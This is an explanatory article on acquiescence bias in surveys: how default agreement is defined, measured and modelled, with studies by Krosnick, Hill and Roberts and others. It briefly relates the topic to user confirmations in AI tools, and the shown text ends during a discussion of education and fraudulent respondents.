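# Acquiescence bias: why people agree by default in surveys, and what it means for confirmations in AI tools

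## What is acquiescence in a survey?

Acquiescence bias is the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It is clearest when a respondent agrees with two opposite statements, such as "I enjoy socializing" and, a few pages later, "I don't enjoy socializing". At least one of those answers probably doesn't reflect how the respondent feels about socializing. If the questionnaire had included only one of the statements, the researcher would have recorded the respondent as sociable or unsociable, depending on the wording, without noticing anything odd.

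*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) describes acquiescence as the endorsement of any assertion in a question, regardless of its content, a definition that later researchers have largely kept. Acquiescence affects three common formats. In the agree/disagree format, the respondent reads a statement ("My overall health is excellent") and reports how far they agree. In the true/false format, the respondent judges whether a claim is true. For example, Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, asked Americans whether it was true that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump. In the yes/no format, the question contains the assertion, as in "Do you favor limiting imports of foreign steel?" All three are agree-style questions, in which the researcher supplies one side of a matter and the respondent accepts or rejects it.

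Researchers like these formats because they are easy to write and quick to administer. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, illustrate this with questions about health, abortion and sadness. Each question needs its own set of answers when asked directly: "excellent" to "poor" for health, "extremely important" to "not important at all" for abortion, and "constantly" to "never" for sadness. If all three are rewritten as statements, they can share one scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", which an interviewer has to read out only once. A question that keeps its own scale is called an item-specific question, and it contains no assertion for the respondent to agree with. Agree-style questions still dominate some fields. Hill and Roberts reviewed 60 articles on why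 people hold false beliefs and found 28 studies that had put a false or conspiratorial statement to respondents, 27 of which used an agree-style question.

### Telling acquiescence apart from other answers

Many people who tick "agree" mean it, but a single answer cannot show which ones do. Hill and Roberts imagine a survey in which 30 percent of respondents answer "true" to the claim that the Obama administration's health care changes created "death panels" with authority over who receives treatment. Those respondents might all believe the claim, they might all have had no idea and answered "true" by default, or they might be any mixture of the two. The problem gets worse as the belief gets rarer, because people who agree by default can then easily outnumber the real believers.

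Asking about the opposite statement as well supplies the missing information. As Saris and colleagues point out, a person who would agree with both "I rarely feel sad" and "I often feel sad" cannot be right both times. But this check depends on the two statements contradicting each other. Somebody who loves dinner with friends and dreads parties might sincerely agree with both socializing statements, and somebody reading quickly might miss the "don't". A better pair is that crime is mainly the fault of individuals and that it is mainly the fault of social conditions, because "mainly" means that both can't be true. Saris and colleagues also raise the possibility that people acquiesce most when they have no opinion to report. In that case, their "agree" would not be hiding a real view, and they might have picked an answer at random if the question had used another format.

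Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, so it depends on the content of the question. A respondent who wants to seem likeable will claim to enjoy socializing and deny disliking it, whereas an acquiescent respondent will agree with both statements. Samuel Messick, in the encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, adds that acquiescence on personality and attitude scales tends to occur where items are vague, ambiguous or so neutral that neither answer looks better. On a question like "Did you vote?", both tendencies favor "yes", so it is hard to tell which one led to a false "yes". Forgetting may also contribute. Krosnick describes an experiment in which Belli and colleagues reduced false claims of voting by alerting respondents to possible memory confusion and encouraging them to think carefully, which suggests that some of the claims were honest mistakes.

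Some respondents favor an option because of its place in the list. According to Krosnick's review, people who read a list of categories lean toward the early ones, while people who hear it usually lean toward the late ones. On rating scales, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", respondents favored the early options in print and also in the two studies that read the scale aloud. Since "agree" commonly comes first, a preference for the first option can look like acquiescence. A researcher can separate the two by putting "disagree" first for half the sample. Respondents who favor the first option will shift toward "disagree", while acquiescent respondents will still agree.

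Another habit is giving every item the same rating, which Krosnick calls nondifferentiation. A respondent rating the importance of equality, freedom and happiness might mark all of them "very important". When the items are statements and the respondent marks "agree" for all of them, the answers look exactly like those of an acquiescent respondent. But nondifferentiation can just as well produce a column of "neither agree nor disagree", and it can only occur where several items share a scale, whereas acquiescence can distort the answer to a single question.

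### The work of answering

To explain acquiescence, we have to identify where the ordinary process of answering a question goes wrong. Krosnick describes four steps in this process, on which researchers widely agree. The respondent works out what the question means and what the researcher wants to know, searches memory for relevant material, combines it into a judgment, and translates that judgment into one of the answers on offer.

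A careful respondent to the statement "I enjoy socializing" first decides what counts as socializing. They might then remember two pleasant dinners and a tedious office party, conclude that they like company in small groups, and choose the closest answer. Effortmark's *Book review* describes how Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divided these steps further in their book *The Psychology of Survey Response*. Recall includes choosing a strategy for searching memory and filling in missing details. Judgment includes checking whether the memories are complete and relevant. Reporting can include editing the answer before giving it, so a respondent may reach an honest judgment but give a different answer.

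Agree-style questions make the reporting step longer. Saris and colleagues give the example "I am usually happy". The respondent has to notice that the researcher is asking about frequency, decide how often they are happy, and convert that frequency into a degree of agreement. With an item-specific question, the respondent could report the frequency directly.

Survey researchers adopted the four-step model as a useful way to sort errors by where they arise, with little direct evidence that respondents go through the steps in that order. It remains the common framework for arguments about acquiescence because the rival explanations differ on which step fails.

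### How researchers noticed the problem

The American psychologist Lee Cronbach studied acquiescence in the 1940s, starting with true/false examinations. A student who tends to write "true" when unsure will get marks for true statements without knowing the answers. As Messick explains, true items are then worse than false items at separating strong students from weak ones.

A hypothetical test shows how large this distortion can get. Suppose the test has ten true statements and ten false ones. A strong student knows nine answers in each half, a weak student knows five, and both answer "true" whenever they are unsure. Both score ten out of ten on the true statements, so that half of the test doesn't measure any difference between them. On the false statements, the strong student scores nine and the weak student scores five.

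By 1946 Cronbach had widened the idea to response sets, which are habits or temporary dispositions that make a person answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. His definition didn't specify how long such a disposition lasts. Douglas Jackson and Messick later proposed the name "response style" for lasting dispositions that reflect personality. Researchers now use the term more broadly for a person's or group's habitual way of using answer options, regardless of the question's content.

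In 1950 Theodor Adorno and colleagues published *The Authoritarian Personality*, which introduced a questionnaire called the F scale. Agreement with any of its statements counted toward a high authoritarianism score, so a person inclined to agree with everything would appear authoritarian. *Validation of Measurement Instruments*, which reviews the criticism of the scale, notes that Adorno and colleagues acknowledged this problem. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, an article in *Psychological Bulletin*, attributes the problem partly to the one-way scoring and partly to ambiguous statements, which leave respondents unsure what they are accepting. It treats acquiescence as something people fall back on when uncertain, and concludes that it was a major factor in authoritarianism scales but not in the MMPI, a widely used personality inventory.

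Acquiescence could also distort the F scale's correlations with other measures. High scorers on the F scale also scored high on measures of ethnocentrism, dogmatism, xenophobia and even suggestibility. *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes*, a report from the Educational Testing Service, warned that acquiescence might account for more of these correlations than the content of the items did. If agreement raises the score on two questionnaires, people who agree readily will score high on both, and the questionnaires will correlate even if the traits are unrelated. Jackson tested this by writing a reversed F scale, in which every statement meant the opposite of the original, and giving both versions to the same people. People who agreed with the originals should have disagreed with the reversals, but they tended to agree with those too.

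The error mattered most for public debate when it affected findings about education. *The American Voter* (1960), by Angus Campbell, Philip Converse, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes, attributed the high F scale scores common among people with little schooling to acquiescence. Less educated respondents agreed more readily, it argued, and the scale counted their agreement as authoritarianism. The book drew on the Michigan election studies of 1952 and 1956, according to the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research.

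Later accounts differ on how much the book established. Hill and Roberts describe it as showing that the link between education and authoritarianism was due only to acquiescence. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) more cautiously describe it as a warning that acquiescence was likely to undermine such research. They also found no relation between education and acquiescence in a high-quality American online panel in 2025, which is a reason not to assume that the two are related in every survey.

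### Competing explanations

One explanation for acquiescence is satisficing, which means giving a good enough answer instead of doing all the mental work the question calls for. In this explanation, people agree because they cut recall and judgment short (weak satisficing) or skip them (strong satisficing). A second explanation is deference, where people agree because the questioner seems to hold the view stated, or has higher status or expertise. A third is response style, the idea that some people are habitually agreeable or that some cultures teach agreement as good manners. Part of what researchers measure may also be an artefact of careless or fraudulent respondents, or of wordings that are meant to be opposite but aren't.

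The three psychological accounts are hard to separate because politeness appears in all of them. It can be a trait of agreeable people, courtesy toward a questioner of higher standing, or a rule of thumb for respondents who have stopped thinking. Saris and colleagues say that each account has some empirical support. Which one applies still matters in practice. An easier question might help if people agree because the work is tiring, but it wouldn't address the cause if they are deferring to the person who asks.

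People may also agree by default when asked about their own recent thinking. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied interviews that researchers use to test draft questionnaires. After respondents answered a question about people being judged by their own actions, some interviewers asked, "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" The team had deliberately chosen interpretations that few people would reach unprompted. Respondents who were asked such yes/no questions affirmed these interpretations over five times as often as those who were asked open questions volunteered them. Acquiescence may not explain the whole difference, because recognizing a thought is easier than recalling it unaided. But many of those who said yes had probably never had the thoughts they confirmed.

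An AI tool may require users to affirm a statement such as "I have reviewed this recommendation" before continuing. The practical question is whether survey evidence can predict how often users will affirm it without reviewing the recommendation.

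## How is default agreement measured, and how large is it?

Survey researchers measure default agreement by comparing answers that would match if people responded only to the content. They can set up this comparison in several ways, and the resulting percentages look alike but measure different quantities. The difference matters to anyone applying a survey percentage to confirmations in AI tools.

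### Asking one person about both sides

The most direct way to measure default agreement is to ask the same person whether they agree with a statement and with its opposite. Krosnick averaged seven studies that did this and found that 22 percent of people agreed with both statements, while 10 percent disagreed with both. People who contradicted themselves were therefore more than twice as likely to do it by agreeing as by disagreeing.

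The 22 percent may include people who agreed twice through carelessness, so it shouldn't be read as the share who agree by default. If careless slips produce two "disagrees" as often as two "agrees", they account for about 10 of the 22 points. The remaining 12 points are a net figure, because people who habitually disagree cancel out some of those who habitually agree.

A researcher can reach the same 12 points by looking at how popular a claim seems under each wording. Take the claim that crime is mainly the fault of individuals. In the positive-keyed version, respondents endorse the claim by agreeing with it. In the negative-keyed version, they read that crime is mainly the fault of social conditions, and endorse the original claim by disagreeing. People who blame individuals both times add equally to both totals. People who agree with both statements add only to the positive-keyed total,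 and people who disagree with both add only to the negative-keyed total. The difference in endorsement is therefore:

(consistent endorsers + both agree) − (consistent endorsers + both disagree) = both agree − both disagree = 22 − 10 = 12 points

This difference is the gap between versions. The calculation is valid only if everyone picks a side both times. A person who agrees with one statement and answers "don't know" to its opposite also widens the gap.

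Krosnick also reports how answers to opposite statements correlate. The correlation should be close to −1, but it averaged only −.22 across more than 40 studies. We can't infer much about the size of acquiescence from this, because the correlation would not change if everyone's agreement rose by the same amount on a long rating scale. It weakens only when some people acquiesce more than others, or when answers contain random error.

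To see how much this matters, suppose that a person's rating of a statement is their opinion plus their tendency to agree, and that their rating of the opposite is minus their opinion plus the same tendency. If opinion, tendency and random error are independent, then:

correlation = (variance of tendency − variance of opinion) / (variance of tendency + variance of opinion + variance of error)

A correlation of −.22 could arise without any acquiescence if random error made up 78 percent of the variance in the ratings. It could also arise without any random error if the variance of the tendency to agree were about 64 percent of the variance of opinion. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the correlation alone.

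### Giving the two versions to different people

People who see both statements may remember the first one and try to be consistent, which would hide some of their default agreement. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each respondent to one statement. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in endorsement larger than sampling error must come from the wording. But because nobody answers both statements, researchers can measure default agreement only for the group and can't tell which individuals agreed by default.

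In ten studies that Krosnick averaged, 52 percent of people agreed with an assertion and 42 percent disagreed with its opposite. This 10-point gap is close to the 12-point gap in the other set of studies.

Researchers can also compare an agree-style question with a forced choice, which presents both sides, such as "Are individuals mainly to blame for crime, or are social conditions?" Krosnick reports that in eight studies, the share of people who agreed with an assertion was on average 14 percentage points higher than the share who chose the same view in a forced choice.

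The 14-point difference is between an agree/disagree question and a forced choice, so only one of the two questions invites agreement. If default agreement adds as much to the positive-keyed version of a statement as it takes from the negative-keyed one, a neutral question should land halfway between them. Gaps of 10 and 12 points between the versions would then put agreement only 5 or 6 points above the forced choice, less than half of what the eight studies found. The studies covered different questions, which may explain some of the discrepancy. But a forced choice also changes what people think about. Someone who reads only that individuals are to blame may sincerely agree, then prefer social conditions once the question mentions them.

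Forced-choice questions have problems too. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, now measures some disputed beliefs by asking which of two opposite statements is more likely to be true. Hill and Roberts prefer this to the usual true/false question, but note that the 2020 survey always listed the two statements in the same order. Respondents who tend to pick whichever option comes first could therefore bias the result.

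Krosnick puts the average acquiescence effect at about 10 percent across all these methods. This figure is best read as a gap, so a reasonable starting estimate of how far a single agree-style question overstates a belief is half of it, about 5 points.

### Balancing a scale

Psychologists usually measure a trait by adding up answers to many statements. They can build in a check for default agreement by writing half of the statements in the opposite direction. A ten-item sociability scale might contain five statements such as "I enjoy parties" and five such as "I prefer to be alone". Respondents score a point for agreeing with each of the first five and for disagreeing with each of the rest. Someone who agrees with all ten scores five, the middle of the scale, instead of the ten they would get if all the statements ran in the same direction, as they do on the F scale.

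The researcher can use the same answers to estimate each person's tendency to agree, by counting "agrees" before reversing any items. The respondent who agreed with everything gets ten on this count, while a sociable person and a solitary person who answer consistently both get five. The main advantage of a balanced scale is that it provides this measure for individuals, and the measure is moderately stable over a few months. A trait score of five could belong to a moderately sociable person or to someone who agreed with every line, and only the count of "agrees" distinguishes them.

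Balancing is little help to a researcher who cares about one particular belief. A reversed question about vaccines can't cancel the bias in "Was Barack Obama born abroad?" Of the 28 false-belief studies that Hill and Roberts identified, only 3 combined the answers into an index. Some studies included both true and false statements, but most of them analyzed the two kinds separately, which loses most of the benefit. None randomly gave respondents a negated version of the same statement.

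### Guessing with no question asked

One way to measure default agreement is to show respondents only the answer options, without a question, and ask them to guess which answer the experimenter has in mind. Krosnick reports that they pick "agree" much more often than "disagree", though with no question to answer they should pick each about equally often.

In *Response tendency in a questionnaire without questions*, Van Heerden and Hoogstraten (1979) gave 197 first-year psychology students in the Netherlands a questionnaire with answer options but no questions. The students preferred "yes" to "no" and "true" to "false", as Americans had in a 1954 study by Irwin Berg and Gerald Rapaport. The order of the options made no difference, so the Dutch students were not just choosing the first option. Berg and Rapaport had found that order did matter, so this result may not hold for other groups.

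These experiments show that people lean toward agreement even when there is no statement to find persuasive. But the Dutch students also preferred "satisfied" to "dissatisfied", so they may have been drawn to positive words in general. Guesses about what an experimenter is thinking also don't show how often people with real opinions misreport them. The results are evidence that people agree by default, but no one can use them to calculate how much answers would differ between versions of a question.

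Questions with known answers come closer to ordinary surveys. Krosnick notes that people answer yes/no and true/false factual questions correctly more often when the right answer is "yes" or "true", and that they choose "true" more often than "false" when they say they are guessing. Their "yes" answers about factual matters are also more likely than their "no" answers to conflict with other informants' reports. This last comparison is useful because it checks answers against an outside source, whereas the other methods compare one survey answer with another.

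### Separating belief from bias

Hill and Roberts turned the randomized design into a simple model. Let Y* be the endorsement that a claim would receive without acquiescence, and let δ (delta) be the shift that acquiescence causes. Default agreement raises endorsement in the positive-keyed version, Y(p), and lowers it in the negative-keyed version, Y(n):

Y(p) = Y* + δ

Y(n) = Y* − δ

In this model, averaging the two observed figures gives Y*. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2δ, so the bias, δ, is half the gap between the two versions.

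One of their questions concerned an event late in the 2016 presidential campaign, when the director of the FBI told Congress that the bureau had found new emails relevant to its investigation of Hillary Clinton's private server. When respondents read that he had alerted Congress, 64 percent endorsed the claim. Another group read that he had kept the discovery to himself, and only 22 percent endorsed the original claim by rejecting this. The model gives:

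Y* = (64 + 22) / 2 = 43 percent

δ = (64 − 22) / 2 = 21 points

A researcher who used only the original wording would report that nearly two thirds of Americans knew about the event, while one who used only the reversed wording would report less than a quarter. The model's estimate is 43 percent, with a bias of 21 points and a gap of 42 points between the two wordings.

Hill and Roberts estimate the same quantities with a regression:

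Y = α + βD + ε

Here D is 1 for people who received the positive-keyed version and −1 for the others, and ε is random error. The intercept α estimates average belief, and β estimates average bias. The regression gives the right midpoint even when the groups differ in size. If 60 percent of respondents had received the positive-keyed version of the FBI question, pooling everyone's answers would have put endorsement at 47 percent instead of 43. If a researcher codes the versions as 1 and 0 instead, the coefficient is the full gap between them, which is twice the bias, so published estimates of "acquiescence bias" can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

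The model assumes that the shift δ is, on average, the same size in both versions. Hill and Roberts say they have not tested this, and advise researchers to publish the results for each version with the corrected estimate. If the shifts differ, the gap is still their sum, but the midpoint no longer equals the true belief. As long as default agreement never lowers measured agreement, true endorsement in the FBI example could be anywhere between 22 and 64 percent.

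Default agreement probably shifts the estimates from the two versions by unequal amounts, especially for rare beliefs. Suppose that 5 percent of people believe a rumor, and that 20 percent of believers and nonbelievers alike answer "true" to anything. In the positive-keyed version, the 5 percent who believe the rumor and a fifth of the other 95 percent answer "true", so 24 percent appear to believe it. In the negative-keyed version, a fifth of the believers accept the denial, so only 4 percent appear to believe the rumor. The gap of 20 points correctly reflects how many people answer by default. But the midpoint is 14 percent, almost three times the true figure, because default agreement miscounts far more nonbelievers than believers.

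"Not sure" answers can cause a similar problem, because Hill and Roberts count them as not endorsing the claim when they calculate these percentages. Someone who has no idea whether the FBI director told Congress, and answers "not sure", counts as not endorsing the claim in either version. If this person answers "true" by default instead, they count as endorsing the claim in the positive-keyed version but still not in the negative-keyed one, so all of the distortion is in the positive-keyed version. If people like this produced the whole gap, the best estimate of knowledge about the FBI director would be 22 percent rather than 43. Researchers observe the gap, but splitting it in half relies on an assumption.

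### What the six surveys found

Hill and Roberts ran three surveys in the United States and three in China between 2016 and 2021, with about 8,000 respondents in total. They recruited people through commercial online platforms, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and a nationally representative panel run by the research organization NORC. They excluded people who failed an attention check. The surveys contained 53 questions, counting more than once a few facts that appeared in several surveys, on topics ranging from conspiracy theories about aircraft vapor trails to China's economic growth.

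Endorsement was higher in the positive-keyed version for 52 of the 53 questions. If wording had no effect and each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in a trillion. The gap varied widely. It was almost zero when Americans were asked whether the Chinese government created the coronavirus as a weapon, and 43 points when Chinese respondents were asked whether Obama was born abroad.

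The table shows five questions from the American survey of December 2020. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of respondents who endorsed the claim. The estimates of belief assume equal shifts in both versions.

| Claim | Positive-keyed | Negative-keyed | Gap (points) | Half the gap (points) | Estimated belief |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The FBI director alerted Congress to new emails | 64% | 22% | 42 | 21 | 43% |
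| The FBI director changed his conclusion that Clinton should face no charges | 44% | 11% | 33 | 16.5 | 27.5% |
| Candidates should accept a narrow election loss | 80% | 52% | 28 | 14 | 66% |
| Trump refused to say whether he would concede | 53% | 32% | 21 | 10.5 | 42.5% |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent so that votes are counted correctly | 24% | 12% | 12 | 6 | 18% |

The question about violence has the smallest gap in the table, but the wording still doubles apparent support.

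The one exception was the theory that American officials planned the attacks of September 11, 2001. Endorsement among Americans was 12.5 points lower in the positive-keyed version. Hill and Roberts suspect that they negated the statement badly, and the wording supports this. The positive-keyed version claimed that certain officials planned the attacks because they wanted a war in the Middle East. The reversed version said that officials tried to prevent the attacks and did not want such a war. Someone who thought the government had been negligent, or had wanted a war anyway, could reject the reversed version without believing that officials planned the attacks. When Hill and Roberts used a more literal negation in China, endorsement was higher in the positive-keyed version.

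Across all 53 questions, the estimated bias averaged about 8 points. This appears to be half the gap, as in the model, because the individual gaps are too large to average only 8. The average gap would then be about 17 points, compared with 10 to 12 in Krosnick's older studies. Many of the newer questions were about obscure claims, so more people may have had no real answer to give. A later replication also found much smaller gaps in a better-quality panel. The half-gap averaged 6.8 points in the American samples and 11.5 in the Chinese ones. This is weak evidence of a national difference because the Chinese respondents answered different questions, some about unfamiliar American conspiracy theories.

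The largest gap Hill and Roberts report between two versions of a question is 46 percentage points. By their own model, the original wording overstates belief by half the gap, which would be 23 points in this case. They say that acquiescence can cause overestimates of 40 or 50 points, but those figures are for the full gap.

### Paying people to be accurate

If people agree by default because nothing depends on their answer, rewarding accuracy might reduce default agreement. In several of the surveys, respondents could earn such a reward. In the 2016 American survey, for example, participants received 60 cents for taking part and could earn up to $4 more. They rated how likely a statement was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100, and Hill and Roberts used a scoring rule that gave participants the best chance of a bonus if they reported their honest estimate.

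The gap works slightly differently on this scale. A person with no idea whether a budget cut was more or less than $60 billion should answer 50 to either version. If everyone instead answers 60 to whichever version they see, the 60 percent chance of "less" implies a 40 percent chance of "more", so the gap is 20 points and the half-gap is 10. In general, the average answers to the two versions should add up to 100, and the gap is the amount above 100.

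Despite the payments, the gaps on these probability questions ranged from 9 to 27 points in China and from 6 to 46 in the United States. The 46-point gap came from a question about the size of a proposed cut to food stamps, in a survey that offered ten cents for each successful round. The rewards were small, and the surveys did not compare paid respondents with an otherwise identical unpaid group. Payment did not remove the bias, but it may have reduced it.

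### When the bias looks like a political difference

Acquiescence can also distort comparisons between political groups, much as Campbell and colleagues argued it did for the relationship between education and authoritarianism. Hill and Roberts tested this with fabricated headlines about the 2016 election from an earlier study by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, which found that people were more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics.

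Hill and Roberts found the same pattern, but its strength depended on the wording. With "not sure" counted as half an endorsement, respondents whose politics matched a fabricated headline endorsed it 15 points more than others in the positive-keyed version and about 8 points more in the negative-keyed version. Their correction adds two terms to a regression of endorsement on political match: the version the respondent received, and the product of version and match. The coefficient on match then estimates the political difference without acquiescence, and the coefficient on the product estimates how much the bias differs between the groups. If acquiescence shifts answers by the same amount in both versions, the corrected difference is halfway between the two results, at about 12 points.

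The gap in these data may not all be acquiescence in the strict sense, which is a tendency to agree regardless of content. That tendency should have appeared in all respondents, but the gap was about 6 points among those whose politics matched the fabricated headlines and virtually zero among those whose politics did not. For these headlines, at least, people seem to have given a statement the benefit of the doubt mainly when they liked what it said.

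## How much of it comes from careless data or question wording?

Psychologists have long disputed whether a general tendency to agree exists. In 1965 Leonard Rorer published "The Great Response-Style Myth" in *Psychological Bulletin*, after a series of very large claims about personality tests. *Response Styles and the Assessment of Psychopathology*, for example, attributed about half of the variation in patients' and students' answers to acquiescence and social desirability.

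*Acquiescence and the Factorial Interpretation of the MMPI* (1960) had based a similar claim on how the test is scored. On some MMPI scales, most of the points come from answering "true". These scales were also the most closely tied to the test's largest factor (a dimension that statisticians infer from answers that rise and fall together). The correlation was above .85 in four analyses. This pattern would arise if people differed mainly in how readily they say "true", but also if "true" usually meant admitting to a symptom, because people with many symptoms would then score high on all of these scales.

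Reversing the items can separate the two explanations. Suppose a psychologist replaces "I sleep badly" with "I sleep well" and awards the point for "false" instead of "true". A person who sleeps badly gets the point on both items, whereas a person who says "true" to everything gets it only on the original. Schmitt and Stults (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, note that studies reversing MMPI items, including two by Rorer and Lewis Goldberg, found high correlations between the original and reversed versions. For the F scale, the questionnaire that had made acquiescence famous, the correlation was only .20. Rorer's doubts therefore seem justified for the MMPI but not for the F scale.

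Defenders of one-way questionnaires relied mostly on another of Rorer's arguments, which Ray (2005) explains in *Acquiescent Response Tendency*: different measures of acquiescence often barely correlate with one another. If different people agree too readily on different questionnaires, it is hard to call agreement a personal style. Ray, who thinks acquiescence is real, replies that the measures do sometimes correlate and that researchers can't tell in advance when they will. Ray looked for predictors without success, and so recommends balanced scales as a precaution.

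Peter Bentler, Douglas Jackson and Samuel Messick proposed a distinction that may explain the weak correlations. They argued that some people agree with any statement, so they accept both "I am happy" and "I am not happy". Others accept almost any description of themselves but reject denials, so they accept "I am happy" and "I am sad" but not "I am not happy". A test that pairs "happy" with "sad" would detect this second group, but a test that pairs "happy" with "not happy" would miss them, so the two tests could differ considerably in whom they identify as acquiescent.

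Default agreement can bias surveys even if people have no stable tendency to agree. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, describes the original idea as a consistent difference between people in how often they agree with items they don't know how to answer. But one person may know nothing about trade and another nothing about medicine, and each may agree by default only on the unfamiliar subject. Agreement on the two subjects would not correlate, but researchers would overstate support for claims about both. Rorer's evidence therefore limits what psychologists can say about individuals, but it doesn't account for a gap between randomly assigned versions of a question.

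### When opposites are not really opposite

Milton Rokeach, whose dogmatism scale counted agreement with any item as dogmatic, objected in 1967 that people may sincerely agree with two supposedly opposite statements. Ray grants this but doesn't think it justifies wording every item in the same direction. If people agree with both statements, the scale's author has misjudged how readers understand them, and would never have found out without asking both.

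Some of Hill and Roberts's paired statements are not exact opposites. One pair said that presidential candidates "should accept" a narrow election loss and that they "need not accept" it. Someone who thinks conceding is admirable but not obligatory can agree with both. In other pairs, both statements can be false. One statement said that Hillary Clinton stumbled at a memorial ceremony and had to be helped into a van, and the other said that she "was healthy and walked herself back to a van". Someone who thinks she was ill but walked unaided will reject both. Sincere agreement with both statements raises the estimate of acquiescence, but sincere rejection of both lowers it, so loose wording does not always exaggerate the bias.

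Hill and Roberts checked whether loose wording had produced their result by repeating the analysis with the 35 questions whose two versions were clearly opposite. Most of these pairs differ only by a "not" or by a swap such as "more" for "less". Endorsement was higher in the positive-keyed version for all 35. The average bias, which is half the gap in endorsement between the two versions, was 8.9 points for these questions and 7.3 points for the other 18. That difference is smaller than its standard error and almost disappears after adjusting for respondents' country.

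Individual questions may still be misleading. The check leaves out four of the five questions tabulated in the previous section, including the one about the FBI director alerting Congress, so some of the people who contributed to those gaps may have answered sincerely. The two versions of the remaining question, about whether new emails changed the director's conclusion on charges, differ only by "did not", and the gap between them is 33 points.

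People make more mistakes when a statement contains "not". Saris and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged statements about numbers, such as "6 is not an even number", and got 35 percent of the negative ones wrong, compared with 2 percent of the affirmative ones. In a 1918 study, people took an average of 1.7 seconds to answer an affirmative question, 3.4 seconds with one negative and 7.6 seconds with a double negative. A 1965 experiment found a much smaller delay, with 1.05 seconds for affirmative statements and 1.32 for negative ones, and a 1966 study found that people processed negative sentences faster. In their own Dutch surveys, Saris and colleagues found that people answered agree/disagree questions less reliably when the questions contained "not".

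Could these mistakes produce the gap by themselves? Suppose that a share p of respondents believes a claim, that nobody acquiesces, and that everyone answers the positive-keyed version correctly. In the negative-keyed version, a share e gets confused by the "not" and gives the opposite answer to the one they intended. Endorsement in that version is then p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and the gap is:

p − [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e] = e(2p − 1)

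The result is positive only if more than half of respondents believe the claim. With an error rate of 35 percent, a claim that 80 percent believe would show a gap of 21 points. A rumor that 10 percent believe would show a gap of −28 points, because many of the 90 percent who reject the rumor would accidentally endorse it when trying to accept the denial. Confusion over "not" may therefore inflate the gap for popular claims, but it should hide acquiescence for fringe beliefs.

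Many of Hill and Roberts's questions also don't contain the word "not." For example, respondents rated how likely it was that China's economic growth in 2015 was above 6.5 percent, or that it was below 6.5 percent. A misplaced "not" can't have caused the gaps on these probability questions.

### When agreement is flattering

On personality questionnaires, people may agree because the statements flatter them. Sadurska (2021), in *Do people have a tendency to agree on anonymous surveys administered online?*, tested this for Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research and tools for better decisions. In the study, 703 people in the United States took a personality test, answering on a six-point scale scored from −3 ("strongly disagree") to +3 ("strongly agree"). Half saw "strongly agree" at the top of the scale, and half saw it at the bottom.

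The average answer was 0.34, slightly on the side of agreement. The order of the options made no significant difference, so people were not simply choosing whatever came first. Sadurska then classified each statement as describing a desirable trait (+1), a neutral trait (0) or an undesirable trait (−1), and fitted a regression to the answers:

agreement = 0.2 + 0.9 × desirability + 0.04 × (1 if "agree" came first)

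When "disagree" comes first, the model predicts an average answer of 1.1 for a desirable trait, 0.2 for a neutral one and −0.7 for an undesirable one. Sadurska interprets the constant of 0.2 as the acquiescence that remains after accounting for desirability. It equals 3.3 percent of the scale's full range, which Sadurska calls minimal.

Sadurska acknowledges that the design can't measure how much of the desirability effect is flattery. Someone who agrees with "I tell the truth" and rejects "I tell a lot of lies" may be trying to look honest or may be honest, and a researcher would need outside evidence of how often they lie to know which. The constant is also hard to interpret. It represents average agreement with neutral statements, so it could be positive without any acquiescence if the neutral traits in the test happened to be common.

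Pairs of equally strong opposite statements could avoid this problem, because real honesty and the wish to look honest would both cancel out when the researcher adds the two ratings. The test contains 15 pairs of opposites, but the averages Sadurska reports for them are inconsistent with one another, so they don't settle the question.

The leftover agreement is also less trivial than it looks. If acquiescence caused all of it, the bias would be 3.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the gap between opposite versions of a question would be almost 7 points.

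### Careless and fraudulent respondents

A few careless people can create a pattern that seems to describe everyone. Schmitt and Stults showed this by simulating 400 people who answered a 30-item questionnaire, in which 4, 8 or 12 items pointed in the opposite direction from the rest. Some of the simulated people were careless. They read a few items, worked out what the questionnaire was about, and gave the same kind of answer to everything that followed.

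In Schmitt and Stults's simulation, when 10 percent of respondents answered carelessly, most of the reversed items formed a separate factor, which a researcher might mistake for a distinct trait. At 15 percent, all of them did. Schmitt and Stults stress that the simulation shows carelessness could produce such a factor, not that it explains the results of any particular study.

Careless answers create a gap between versions only if careless respondents choose "true" more often than "false". Respondents who choose between the two at random will endorse a claim half the time in either version, which pulls both results toward 50 percent.

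Whether careless answers count as an artefact depends on who gives them. Bored members of the public who tick "true" without reading are agreeing by default, so a study of acquiescence should include them. Answers from bots, or from people who invent a degree to qualify for a paid survey, provide no information about the public.

### The dispute over education

Fraudulent respondents appear to have misled researchers about the link between education and acquiescence. The traditional view is that people with less schooling acquiesce more. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of attitudes to family and gender roles across Europe, cites several earlier papers that found this, and says the same of older people. Conrad and colleagues found that their yes/no follow-up questions had an especially strong effect on less educated respondents, but also on younger ones. Ray interprets a study of 177 Australian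 students as showing that acquiescence falls with education. The two halves of a balanced dogmatism scale should have correlated negatively, and they did so more strongly among third-year students (−.51) than first-year students (−.34). But these groups contained only 51 and 74 people, respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Hill and Roberts originally reported the traditional result too, from their December 2020 American survey. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein then found an error in the data. The survey company had recorded the education of 14 of the 2,055 respondents as −3105, its code for "none of the above". Hill and Roberts had treated education as a number that rose through eight categories, so the regression placed these 14 people thousands of steps below everyone else, and they influenced the estimated slope far more than all the other respondents.

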